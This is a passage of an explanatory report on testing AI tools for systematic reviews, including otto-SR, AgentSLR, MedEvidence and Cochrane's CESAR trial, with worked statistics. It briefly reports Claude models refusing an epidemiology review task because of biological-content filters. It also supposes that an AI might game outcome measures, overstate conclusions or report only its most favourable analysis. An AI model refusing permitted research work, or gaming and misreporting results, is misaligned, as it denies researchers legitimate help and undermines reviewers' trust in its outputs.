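Suppose the AI and the published review each get ten of 100 numbers from the blanket trials wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on four. They then differ on 12 numbers, and judges settle all 12 correctly. The corrected standard still contains the four shared errors, so the AI scores 94 per cent against it although only 90 of its numbers are right.

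Suppose a student extracts the same 100 numbers without seeing the review and also gets ten wrong, but makes none of the four errors that the AI and the review share. The student's correct answers on those four numbers count as errors under the standard, so the student scores 86 per cent. The AI therefore appears eight points more accurate than the student, although both got ten numbers wrong.

If the judges in phase 2 looked only at discrepancies between otto-SR and the original reviews, this effect could explain part of otto-SR's 13.4-point lead over the human researchers, but probably not all of it. For the two to be equally accurate, otto-SR and the original reviewers would have had to give the same wrong answer on about 6.7 per cent of the data points, even if the human researchers had got all of those right. Plain mistakes affected about a tenth of the trials in the largest re-extraction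 study, so otto-SR would have had to copy or repeat most of the reviewers' errors.

The remedy for extraction is to judge a random sample of the agreements as well. Then

true accuracy = measured accuracy − (share of items agreed × error rate among them)

In the example, the AI and the review agree on 88 of the 100 numbers and four of those 88 are wrong, so the true accuracy is 0.94 − 0.88 × (4 ÷ 88), or 0.90. A sample of agreements need not be large to be useful. If judges check 100 at random and find no errors, the error rate among the agreements is probably below 3 per cent.

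### Estimating what nobody found

In screening, both sides can miss the same eligible study. Such studies are rare, so sampling the rejected records is a poor way to find them. Capture-recapture, a method for counting animals that has already been applied to two lists of studies, can at least estimate how many both sides missed.

Suppose that human reviewers find 70 eligible studies, the machine finds 85, and 60 are on both lists. Judges check the 10 that only the people found and the 25 that only the machine found, and confirm that all are eligible. The machine has then found 85 of the 95 known studies, a recall of 89 per cent. Its true recall is lower if there are eligible studies that both sides missed.

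The people's list can serve as a sample of the eligible studies. The machine found 60 of those 70, or 86 per cent. If its 85 studies are 86 per cent of the total, the total is

70 × 85 ÷ 60 ≈ 99

About four studies are therefore missing from both lists. This estimate is uncertain even if its assumptions hold. A standard variance formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 94 to 104 for the total number of studies. Since 95 are already known, the range for the number missing is zero to about nine.

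Wrong verdicts also distort the estimate. If five of the studies that only the machine found were really ineligible, the machine's list would shrink to 80 and the estimated total to 93.

The method assumes that studies people overlook are no harder for the machine to find than any others. Suppose that 20 more eligible trials are listed only in a registry that neither side searched. The two lists still contain 70 and 85 studies, with 60 on both, and the estimate is still 99, but the true total is now about 119 and the machine's recall is 71 per cent.

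For the twelve Cochrane reviews, the estimate depends on how many of their 64 studies otto-SR found, which is unresolved. If it found all of them, the formula gives 64 × 114 ÷ 64, or 114, meaning nothing is missing. If it found 60, the estimate is 122, about four more than the 118 that otto-SR and the reviews found between them. Both estimates will be too low if otto-SR screened only what the original reviews' queries returned.

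### Objections to the study

All the evidence on otto-SR comes from its developers, who designed the tests and reported the results. The project's page carries a warning that the preprint has not passed peer review and that doctors should not rely on it. The team includes David Moher, a methodologist who also worked on the REPRISE project and has no obvious reason to favor AI. His involvement makes careless methods less likely, but it does not replace independent testing.

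Outsiders have had little opportunity to test otto-SR. The UBC Wiki page's author spoke to the developers and made suggestions, but the page stated in July 2025 that an assessment was impossible without access to the tool. The developers offered access to a beta version once one was ready. According to the page, they had still not released otto-SR publicly in 2026, although people could sign up for a preview. Cochrane has put otto-SR on the reserve list for its own trial of AI tools.

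Contamination could have helped otto-SR find the 64 studies in the published reviews, but it is a poor explanation for the 50 that were not in them.

The scores are also hard to apply now because they come from GPT-4.1 and o3-mini with particular prompts, and both models date from the first half of 2025. A released version would probably run on newer models, which might well do better but could make different mistakes. The developers would have to repeat the tests to find out.

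## AgentSLR: checking each stage and trusting the conclusion

The obvious way to supervise an AI system that carries out a review is to check each stage. otto-SR's developers scored screening, extraction and risk-of-bias ratings separately, and a guideline panel would like to infer from good scores on each that the conclusion is sound. AgentSLR, a system for epidemiology reviews, has unusually detailed scores for its stages, but its developers did not score the final report.

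### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for checking steps in a 2022 post for Ought, the non-profit that developed Elicit. They distinguish outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results, from process-based systems, which follow steps that people understand and supervise directly. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses is outcome-based. Engineers, by contrast, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because similar telescopes had succeeded.

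Their example of a process is a literature review by someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied similar people, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They discard the papers that fail any test and summarise the rest. If none are left, they relax the question and start again.

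Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring this approach. For many important questions, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, nobody can observe the outcome in time to learn from it. And a capable enough system trained on a measure of its results may find ways to score well without doing good work. Both reasons apply to systematic reviews. Nobody can look up the true effect of weighted blankets, and a system trained on readers' approval could learn to write conclusions that sound more certain than the evidence allows.

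The post concedes that end-to-end training has usually worked best in machine learning, and a commenter doubted that developers would keep the steps readable once optimising the whole system gave better results. Another reply to Ought suggested that people should spend their limited supervision time on specifying the outcome better. This would not help much with a review, because it is easy to specify the desired outcome (a correct estimate, described with the right degree of confidence) but much harder to tell whether a system has achieved it.

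### Debugging with the answers at hand

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought tried process supervision on questions about trial papers. A developer splits a task into a few language-model calls and runs them on papers for which people have already written down the correct answers. The developer then inspects the record of every call, finds the one that failed, improves it, often by splitting it further, and repeats.

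One task was to say whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The starting version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to answer from it. It misclassified 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the program had failed to pick the paragraph that said so most clearly. The team fixed this mainly by questioning the model about every paragraph and combining the answers.

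| Question about the trial | Test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did it compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |

Accuracy on a separate set of questions about language-processing papers rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

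Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A simple keyword search answered the first question correctly 94 per cent of the time, but the second only 10 per cent of the time. On the last question, the papers gave information for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59 per cent, higher than the starting version.

The readable steps did help the developers find the cause of the errors. On the last question, accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent when they gave the same model the right passages, which showed that it had been choosing passages badly rather than misreading them. But Reppert and colleagues had the correct answers to check against, whereas a guideline panel would not and would first have to notice that something was wrong.

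Press and others (2022) found that even when a language model had correctly answered every part of a question, it got the whole question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Having the model reason step by step lowered that rate. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to test a whole task as well as its parts.

### How AgentSLR scores each stage

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduces AgentSLR, which runs a review and scores its stages against human work. That work comes from the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group, whose epidemiologists review research on diseases that the World Health Organization considers likely to cause epidemics, such as Ebola and Zika. The dataset contains 16,248 articles on seven pathogens, with the group's screening decisions. It also has 3,808 records of epidemiological parameters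 such as fatality rates, 687 of mathematical models of transmission, and 189 of outbreaks.

The developers tested five language models: DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and Z.AI's GLM-4.7. They also tried two Claude models, but these refused the task, which the developers attribute to filters for dangerous biological content.

| Stage | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Best model |
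|---|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 0.62 | 0.77 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Screening full texts after AI abstract screening | 0.52 | 0.77 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Extracting parameters | 0.50 | 0.59 | GPT-5.2 |
| Extracting transmission models | 0.65 | 0.68 | Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 |
| Extracting outbreaks | 0.75 | 0.84 | GPT-5.2 |
| Average of the three kinds of extraction | 0.61 | 0.67 | GPT-5.2 |

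No model was best at everything, and none averaged above 0.67 on extraction. More expensive models were not reliably better. GPT-5.2 cost about 96 times as much to run as gpt-oss-120b and scored slightly lower across all the stages.

Scoring extraction is difficult because one article may report several estimates of the same quantity, and nothing links a particular AI record to a particular expert record. The developers therefore score three things separately. Flagging measures whether the system noticed that an article contains a given type of data. Counting compares the number of records, so if the experts made two and the AI made five, the AI gets credit for two and a penalty for three, whatever the records contain. Extraction compares the contents of matched records, after scoring every possible pair for similarity:

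similarity = Σ wₖ × (number of values in both records ÷ number of values in either record)

The sum runs over the fields of the record, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. For a field with a single value, the fraction is 1 if the records agree and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

Suppose the experts found two transmission models in an article and the AI found three. SIR models divide a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and SEIR models add people who carry the infection but can't yet pass it on. With equal weight on the type of model and the control measures it covers, the similarities are:

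| | AI: SIR, vaccination | AI: SIR, treatment | AI: SEIR, quarantine and vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: SIR, vaccination | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expert: SEIR, quarantine and vaccination | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The algorithm matches each expert record with its identical AI record. The AI's treatment model has no matching expert record, which lowers the count score but not the extraction score.

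Separate scores for each stage help a developer find the cause of an error, but the extraction score alone is a poor measure of how complete the table of evidence is. It covers only articles that both the AI and the experts included, and only the records that could be matched between the two. For Lassa fever, gpt-oss-120b produced about a third as many parameter records as the experts did, and its extraction score of 0.55 doesn't account for that shortfall.

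The automatic score also understates accuracy on numbers, because it requires an exact match. gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.14 and 0.23 on parameter values, depending on the disease. But when epidemiologists compared a sample of its records with the articles, they judged 81 per cent of the values correct. The developers suspect that the score counts equivalent numbers in different formats as errors.

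For transmission models, by contrast, the automatic score was more favourable than the epidemiologists' judgement. Measured against the group's records, gpt-oss-120b's flagging had a precision of 0.90, but the epidemiologists judged only 40 per cent of its records relevant. The automatic score leaves out articles that the original reviewers had rejected, which may explain part of the gap. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant usable with moderate supervision, the six epidemiologists rated the system's competence at 4.2 for parameters, 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for transmission models.

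### The report that nobody scored

AgentSLR can also turn its outbreak data into a report. Ordinary code builds the tables and figures, and a language model writes the text, criticises it and revises it. The model may interpret the data only in labelled passages, and the software puts back any table or figure that the model drops. The only check on the surrounding text is the model's own criticism.

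*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* gives several reasons for not scoring the reports. A fair comparison would need human reports on the same articles, and none exist because the developers could download only 27 per cent of the group's collection. The epidemiologists also said that screening and extraction take most of their time, and that they usually settle the research questions and the variables for meta-analysis after assembling the evidence, whereas Cochrane reviewers settle both beforehand in a protocol. Language models also tended to over-interpret the data when the developers let them summarise freely, which could be dangerous in public health. This tendency is a good reason not to publish unchecked reports, but it also makes writing the report the step that most needs testing.

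### Giving models the right studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested that step by itself. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. A typical question is how closing a hole in the heart with a device compares with medication for preventing strokes. The model chooses from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

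The model receives the studies the Cochrane reviewers used, so it can't fail by missing a study in the search or screening. For 215 of the 329 studies, it receives only the abstract. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the studies with usable numbers in the text provided carried at least 75 per cent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 per cent of the questions (95 per cent confidence interval 56 to 68). Reasoning models did not consistently outperform the others, and extra medical training usually made models worse. Models did worst when the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain, and telling the models to assess study quality did not remove the problem.

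DeepSeek V3 scored 92 per cent when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41 per cent when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models are not sceptical enough of weak studies. That is probably part of the explanation, but DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported, so the 92 per cent partly means that when a model reads each study correctly, it also reads them correctly together.

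Sound studies can also fail to point to the right answer on their own. If three trials each find a difference of −1 with a standard error of 0.7, none is statistically significant, but together they give −1 with a confidence interval from −1.8 to −0.2. A model that answers "no difference" has failed to combine the numbers, and being more sceptical of the trials would not help. The prompt asked for a rationale and an answer rather than a meta-analysis, so a system that calculates the pooled estimate with ordinary software might do better.

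The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. Some disagreements may also be about wording, because reviewers distinguish "no difference" from "uncertain effect" differently. On the other hand, the reviews appeared between 2014 and 2024, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

### How errors pass from stage to stage

If the system wrongly rejects an article, nobody extracts its data. AgentSLR studied this kind of loss with gpt-oss-120b. When the model screened both the abstracts and the full texts, its final F1 was 0.77. When it screened only the full texts of articles that human reviewers had passed, F1 rose to 0.87. Part of this gain comes from how the comparison was set up. The reference standard was the same reviewers' final decisions, so their abstract screening could not lose an eligible article, whereas a new human team would have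 lost some.

Recall in the two versions was 0.81 and 0.92. These figures are probably averages of recall on eligible articles and recall on ineligible ones, as they are for ReviewPilot, because none of the 70 screening recalls for individual pairs of model and disease is below 0.49, and a system that rejected every article would average 0.50. If gpt-oss-120b correctly rejected 90 per cent of the ineligible articles, an average of 0.81 would mean it found only 72 per cent of the eligible ones.

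Losses also build up when every stage is good. Suppose an AI system's search finds 95 per cent of the eligible trials, its abstract screening keeps 95 per cent of those, and its full-text screening keeps 90 per cent of the remainder. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81

so about a fifth of the evidence is missing. (That this equals AgentSLR's average is a coincidence.) The multiplication is exact if testers measure each stage on the trials that survived the one before. If they measure each stage on all the eligible trials, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.80, if the stages lose different trials, to 0.90, if they lose the same ones.

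The harm depends on which trials are missing. Suppose there are 100 trials of equal size, half of which found a difference of −2 and half no difference, so the average is −1. If the 19 missing trials are a random sample, the average stays close to −1 and the confidence interval becomes about 11 per cent wider. If all 19 found no difference, the average becomes −1.23. This kind of bias is a realistic worry because, in the large evaluation by Bridge Medical Consulting, the AI's extraction was less complete for non-significant findings.

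Extraction errors can do more damage than missing trials. Suppose ten trials, each with 100 people per group, used a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points. In one trial, the AI enters the groups' standard errors (10 ÷ √100, or 1) as standard deviations. The software then calculates the standard error as 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1, and gives the trial 100 times its proper weight. This mistake multiplies a trial's weight by the number of people in each group, which is why the factor was about forty in the earlier example.

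If nine of the trials found a difference of −1 and the affected trial found −4, the correct pooled estimate is −1.30. With the error it is −3.75, because the affected trial now has 92 per cent of the weight. Only two of the 60 numbers in the table of extracted data are wrong, so the extraction is 97 per cent accurate, which is higher than otto-SR's accuracy, but the estimated benefit of the treatment nearly triples.

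### What stage checks miss

A person who checks each stage against the eligibility criteria will not notice that the criteria fit the wrong question. The last step of Ought's iron example has this risk. An AI that finds no good trials in healthy adults might relax the question and accept trials in people with anaemia. Every later stage could then follow the new criteria perfectly, and the report might still present the result as advice for healthy adults.

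Screening and extraction scores don't show whether the search was complete. AgentSLR's tests cover only articles that the developers could download freely, and its screening criteria accept only articles in English. To see whether the restriction to free articles mattered, the developers obtained 1,004 paywalled articles and ran the system on these and a matched sample of free ones. F1 for full-text screening was 0.92 on the paywalled articles and 0.86 on the free ones, and scores at the other stages differed less. The system can evidently handle paywalled articles, but the test does not show whether those articles report the same findings as the free ones. If they don't, a review of only the free articles will be biased.

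A checker can also make the same mistakes as the system. After extracting a value, AgentSLR prompts the same model to find a passage that supports it. The epidemiologists found several cases where the model confused the attack rate (the share of a population that becomes ill in an outbreak) with seroprevalence (the share whose blood shows signs of past infection). A model that confuses the two can quote a real passage about seroprevalence as evidence for an attack rate, and a second model or a hurried person may accept that evidence.

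The epidemiologists also found that the system did not always separate an article's own results from earlier results the article cited. The number and the quotation would both be in the article, but the review could count the earlier study twice.

Finally, a conclusion can be overstated even if every number in it is right. A checker who finds −1.30 in both the table and the text may approve the sentence "weighted blankets reduce insomnia", although the evidence supports only "may reduce". This kind of error is likely, given the reluctance to express uncertainty that Polzak and colleagues measured.

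### Checks across stages

Supporters of process supervision could reply that combining the stages is itself a step that people can supervise. Many of the errors above become visible when someone compares information from different stages or trials. In the table of standard deviations, for example, nine trials would have values near 10 and one would have a value of 1, which is implausible for the same questionnaire.

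A team can also measure overall recall directly. If the reviewers already know of twenty eligible trials, they can track them from the search to the final table and see where any are lost. Well-known trials are probably easier to find, so the estimate is likely to be too high, but it doesn't require multiplying scores from separate tests.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the meta-analysis with different data or assumptions to see whether the result changes. Here are four versions for the ten trials, including a random-effects meta-analysis, which weights the trials more evenly.

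| Analysis | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | −1.30 | −2.18 to −0.42 |
| With the extraction error | −3.75 | −4.02 to −3.49 |
| With the error, random-effects method | −1.45 | −2.84 to −0.07 |
| With the error, affected trial left out | −1.00 | −1.92 to −0.08 |

A supervisor who saw only the last three rows would know that the result depends on a single trial and which paper to open, but not what the right answer is. Leaving out any of the other nine trials changes the estimate by less than 0.03. An hour spent checking that trial's paper therefore does more for the conclusion than an hour spent on the rest of the table.

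Sensitivity analysis also makes stage scores more useful. If overall recall is 0.81 and the system found ten trials, about two are probably missing. If the team adds two imaginary trials of the same size that found no difference, the estimated benefit with the correct data shrinks from −1.30 to −1.08 (confidence interval −1.88 to −0.28) but remains statistically significant. It would take about twelve such trials to make the result non-significant, far more than the two expected to be missing. Fewer would be enough if the missing trials pointed to harm.

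These analyses can't reveal an error that affects all the trials alike, such as a badly framed question or a questionnaire that exaggerates every treatment's effect. An AI that runs many versions of an analysis might also report only the most favorable one, so the protocol should list the versions in advance.

The wording of the conclusion needs a separate check, and a simple one could use the five answers in MedEvidence. A reviewer who has seen the tables but not the AI's text chooses one of the five answers, then compares it with the AI's conclusion. The logic is the same as for independent data extraction. If the reviewer chooses "uncertain effect" and the AI reports a benefit, someone has to go back to the evidence before the panel sees the report.

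## CESAR and the extraction study: AI and human teams on reviews in progress

Nearly all the scores in the earlier sections come from giving an AI system a review that people had already finished, which is still the usual method. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies from a published review of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. In *AI-enabled systematic review platforms*, evaluators at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine tested three commercial platforms by replicating three recent reviews. The alternative is a study within a review, an experiment on review methods that researchers run inside a review they are carrying out.

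### What an unfinished review can show

When a study tests AI by rerunning a published review, that review usually supplies the right answers, so its authors score 100 per cent by definition. In a review still in progress, one group can work with the AI and another without it, and adjudicators who do not know which group gave which answers can check both against the papers. The group without AI may then prove less accurate. Contamination is also less of a threat, because no model can have been trained on a review that has not been written yet.

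When a review is still in progress, researchers can log how long each group takes, which published reviews seldom record, and watch how people use the AI's output when they have a real review to finish. Rerunning a published review tests the model, but an oversight method also depends on whether a busy person notices the model's mistakes.

Such studies are harder to arrange because review teams have to do some of the work twice. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (2022) describes a test of RobotReviewer, an older machine-learning tool for rating risk of bias, in two reviews in progress. The researchers wanted to compare the tool with manual assessment, but neither project leader was interested, so the researchers compared two ways of using it instead.

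### The extraction study

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI-assisted with human-only data extraction in six ongoing reviews of medical and other interventions. In the AI-assisted arm, Anthropic's model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other arm, people did everything. The 63 included studies yielded 9,341 data elements, meaning single items such as a mean age or a number of dropouts. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which arm had produced them. In the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the researchers call their reference standard "enhanced human data extraction".

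| | AI extraction, human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors, share of all items | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Major errors per study (calculated) | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Sensitivity here is the share of the items reported in a paper that the team extracted correctly. Both teams' entries were nearly always right, and most errors were omissions. Omissions are harder to catch, because a checker can compare an entered number with the paper but has to search the whole paper to find a missing one.

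A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. The two arms made major errors at almost the same high rate, about four per study of about 148 items.

The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be for 9,341 independent items, but items from one paper share a reader and the same confusing tables. Even a correlation of 0.05 between items from the same study would make the intervals nearly three times as wide, and they would overlap. The researchers also seem to have become more cautious, since the preprint concluded that a language model can improve accuracy, while the published paper says only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

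The two arms agreed on 77.2 per cent of the items and differed on the other 2,130 or so. The AI-assisted arm was wrong on 9 per cent of all items and the human arm on 11 per cent, so at most 20 per cent of items had an error in one or both arms. The arms therefore differed on at least 260 items where neither was wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that assessing agreement and classifying errors required subjective judgement.

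AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. For a review with 50 studies, the saving would be about 34 hours, or 3 per cent of the 1,110 hours that a median review took in the older study of labour. In a smaller test, *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that ChatGPT extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, compared with about 36 minutes for people alone, a saving of 22 minutes.

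Because a person verified all of Claude's work, the 91 per cent describes Claude and the checker together. A careful checker correcting a poor extraction could produce the same figure as a checker merely approving a good one. Real reviews also take so long to finish that models change in the meantime. By the time the study appeared in December 2025, newer models had replaced all three versions of Claude it used (2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet).

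A protocol from June 2026, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, describes a similar planned comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 published trials in children instead of ongoing reviews. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, and ask the model to find its own errors.

### How CESAR works

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of these, 89 per cent had used an automation tool, but many had stopped using tools they had tried. The most common barrier was not knowing how well a tool performed.

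The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods, or CESAR, is meant to fill that gap. Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria and the American research institute RTI International, who led the extraction study, also leads CESAR. The protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), is based on the adaptive platform trial, a design that doctors used to test Covid-19 treatments. In this design, several treatments share one control group, and researchers can drop a treatment that does badly or add a new one without restarting the trial. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the usual Cochrane process, in which two trained researchers work independently.

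According to Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the study will run for six to eight months within 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It covers abstract screening, full-text screening, and data extraction. For each task, the team will compare people working without the tool, the tool with human involvement, and the tool alone.

Block randomisation assigns work to the tools in small batches so that each tool gets about the same amount. In a block of four reviews, for example, two would go to one tool and two to the other, in random order.

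CESAR has a tool-only arm, which the extraction study lacked. Comparing a tool working alone with the same tool used by people shows what the people add. Recchia and colleagues found this baseline missing from earlier work on supervision, where checkers often did no better than someone who simply believed the model. CESAR is not a sandwiching experiment, because its participants are Cochrane reviewers who could do the task themselves. It can show whether experts supervise these tools well, but not whether novices could.

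The team will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. As with a second human screener, a second run helps only if it misses different studies from the first. Ten runs in a day will not show whether the tool changes when its developer updates the underlying model. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 study, with its gaps of a week and a month, would come closer to testing that.

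The team will measure accuracy and time, ask users how easy each tool is to use, and trace how errors affect the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. In *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner says that many people accept AI in reviews as long as it does not change the findings, but that nobody has measured how often it does.

### How Cochrane chose the tools

Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers in late 2025. Its staff kept 18 that covered the right stages, were already in use, had undergone some evaluation and would be affordable on a larger scale. They scored these and passed the best nine to seven volunteers from a joint AI methods group. The volunteers removed two because they had no public evaluation studies and ranked the other seven. The top two were Laser AI, made by Evidence Prime, and Nested Knowledge. The other five went on a reserve list.

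The scoring drew on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence SynthEsis), recommendations and guidance for tool developers and reviewers. Nested Knowledge scored highest of the nine on alignment with RAISE, with 8 out of 10. Laser AI scored 6, below otto-SR and Elicit at 7, so the final ranking must have weighed other things. Cochrane judged the proposals on what developers told it and had not yet used the tools in practice. It would have preferred open-source software, but the only open-source tool among the final seven could not extract data.

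Cochrane also excluded tools whose agents carry out several tasks without human oversight, and favoured those that show users every automated decision and let them reverse it.

Cochrane states in its announcement that being chosen is not an endorsement. It allows authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Cochrane also issued a joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also produce or support reviews. Under that statement, researchers remain responsible for the final output and must report their use of AI.

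The March 2026 edition of RAISE turns this into five categories of use. Reviewers may use some outputs directly if they allow for their limitations. Other outputs need a person to check them, serve only as ideas or as a supplement, or are acceptable only if the team validates the tool within the review. The last category is outputs too unreliable to use at all. The category can depend on the task as well as the tool. For instance, reviewers may use AI search agents such as Elicit to explore a subject, but not for the formal search.

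### The stopping rules

CESAR needs a definition of bad performance to decide when to drop a tool, but reviewers have not agreed on one. Its screening limits and its limit for extraction sensitivity come from a survey of what people in the field expect of AI. Its limits on major errors appear to come from the extraction study, and its usability limits come from a textbook on a standard 100-point questionnaire.

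| Measure | Drop the tool if its score is | Or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction: sensitivity | below 90% | below 98% |
| Extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2.5% |
| Usability score | below 57 | below 75 |

The first limit is a minimum that three quarters of the survey's respondents would set higher. The second is high enough that only a quarter would raise it, but a tool fails it only if even an optimistic reading of its results falls below it.

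Suppose that 50 studies are eligible and a tool finds 42. Its sensitivity is 84 per cent, which is above the first limit. The upper end of the confidence interval is about 92 per cent, below 95, so the team drops it. A tool that finds 45 has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and an upper end of about 96, so it stays. These figures use Wilson's interval, a common method for proportions, under which a tool with *n* eligible studies to find stays if

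observed sensitivity ≥ 0.95 − 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ n)

For 50 studies the right-hand side is 0.89. If a tool finds 44 of them, the decision depends on the method, because Wilson's interval ends at 94.4 per cent and the wider "exact" interval at 95.5. With about twenty or more eligible studies, the 80 per cent limit has no effect under either method, because any tool that fails it also fails the other limit.

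The rule is lenient when there are few studies to find, as this calculation shows.

| Eligible studies | Fewest the tool must find | Chance of staying if its true sensitivity is 95% | Chance of staying if it is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 97% | 47% |
| 50 | 45 | 96% | 22% |
| 200 | 184 | 98% | under 1% |

This leniency protects a good tool from bad luck at an early analysis, but updates often add only a few studies. The twelve Cochrane reviews that otto-SR repeated originally included 64 studies in total, and otto-SR added 50. If CESAR's updates add studies at a similar rate and each tool gets half the reviews, each might have about 25 eligible studies to find. A tool that misses 15 per cent of them would have nearly an even chance of staying.

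However, the rule would also reject many human reviewers. The human pair in otto-SR's tests had a sensitivity of 82 per cent, so it would find 41 of the 50 studies and fail. Both arms of the extraction study fell below the 90 per cent limit for extraction, if CESAR defines sensitivity in the same way. A dropped tool has therefore fallen short of its users' expectations, but it may still be more accurate than the reviewers it would replace. It may be reasonable to hold a tool to a higher standard, because a tool that Cochrane recommended to everyone could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of reviews, while different human teams make different mistakes.

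The rule for major errors needs clarifying, because the upper end of an interval is the optimistic end for sensitivity but the pessimistic end for an error rate. The AI-assisted arm of the extraction study had an interval from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent. If the rule is read literally, the arm would be dropped because 2.8 is above 2.5. If the team means the optimistic end, as Gartlehner's explanation of the rule implies, the arm would stay because 2.2 is below 2.5.

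### Results so far, and limits

Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results later in the year. No results appear to have come out by 14 October, when Tahmasebi and colleagues published their account of the project.

The results will cover 10 to 15 reviews that the researchers chose for convenience. Teams that agree to try AI are probably more comfortable with software than the average team. The statistics will be exploratory and descriptive, so a small difference between the tools, or between a tool and people, will not show which is better. If a tool from the reserve list joins late, it will also work on different reviews from the tool it replaced, and those reviews may be easier or harder.

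Using updates creates another problem, because the earlier version of each review is public and a model may have seen which studies and data it included. This should not help much with trials published since then, but it could inflate the scores if the team also counts older studies, so the protocol's readers will need to see results for new studies separately. Updates are also easier than new reviews for both people and machines, because an earlier team has already tested the search and the eligibility criteria.

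RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and bought a stake in the company in 2024. Gartlehner declares this in his slides and says he has no personal financial or other relationship with either developer. Nested Knowledge's high score on RAISE makes its selection easy to defend, and fixing the stopping rules in advance leaves less room for favouritism. Favouritism could still affect whether an error is classed as major or moderate, so it will matter whether the people who classify errors know which tool made them.

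### Has an AI done a whole new review against a human team?

No published trial seems to have had an AI system and a human team each produce a complete review of the same new question and then compared the results. CESAR will not do this either, because it leaves out the search, the risk-of-bias ratings and the writing of the conclusions.

Some trials of single review steps test very little. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a randomised crossover trial in which OpenAI's o3 extracted data from papers on infectious diseases. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as the theme, the place and a short summary. None was for an effect estimate or the number of participants, and Challener and O'Horo point out that all seven could have been filled in from the abstract.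 The trial's perfect score for extraction is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would extract the data that a meta-analysis needs.

A trial of whole reviews would take a lot of labor. At the older median of 1,110 hours per review, human teams would need more than ten person-years to answer 20 questions. The York and Oregon teams reached different headline findings on rhBMP-2 from the same patient records, so each question would need two human teams to show whether an AI differs from people more than people differ from each other. This would double the hours. Adjudicators would then have to judge three complete reviews per question, and some of the differences between them would have no right answer.

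## What it costs to check a machine-made review

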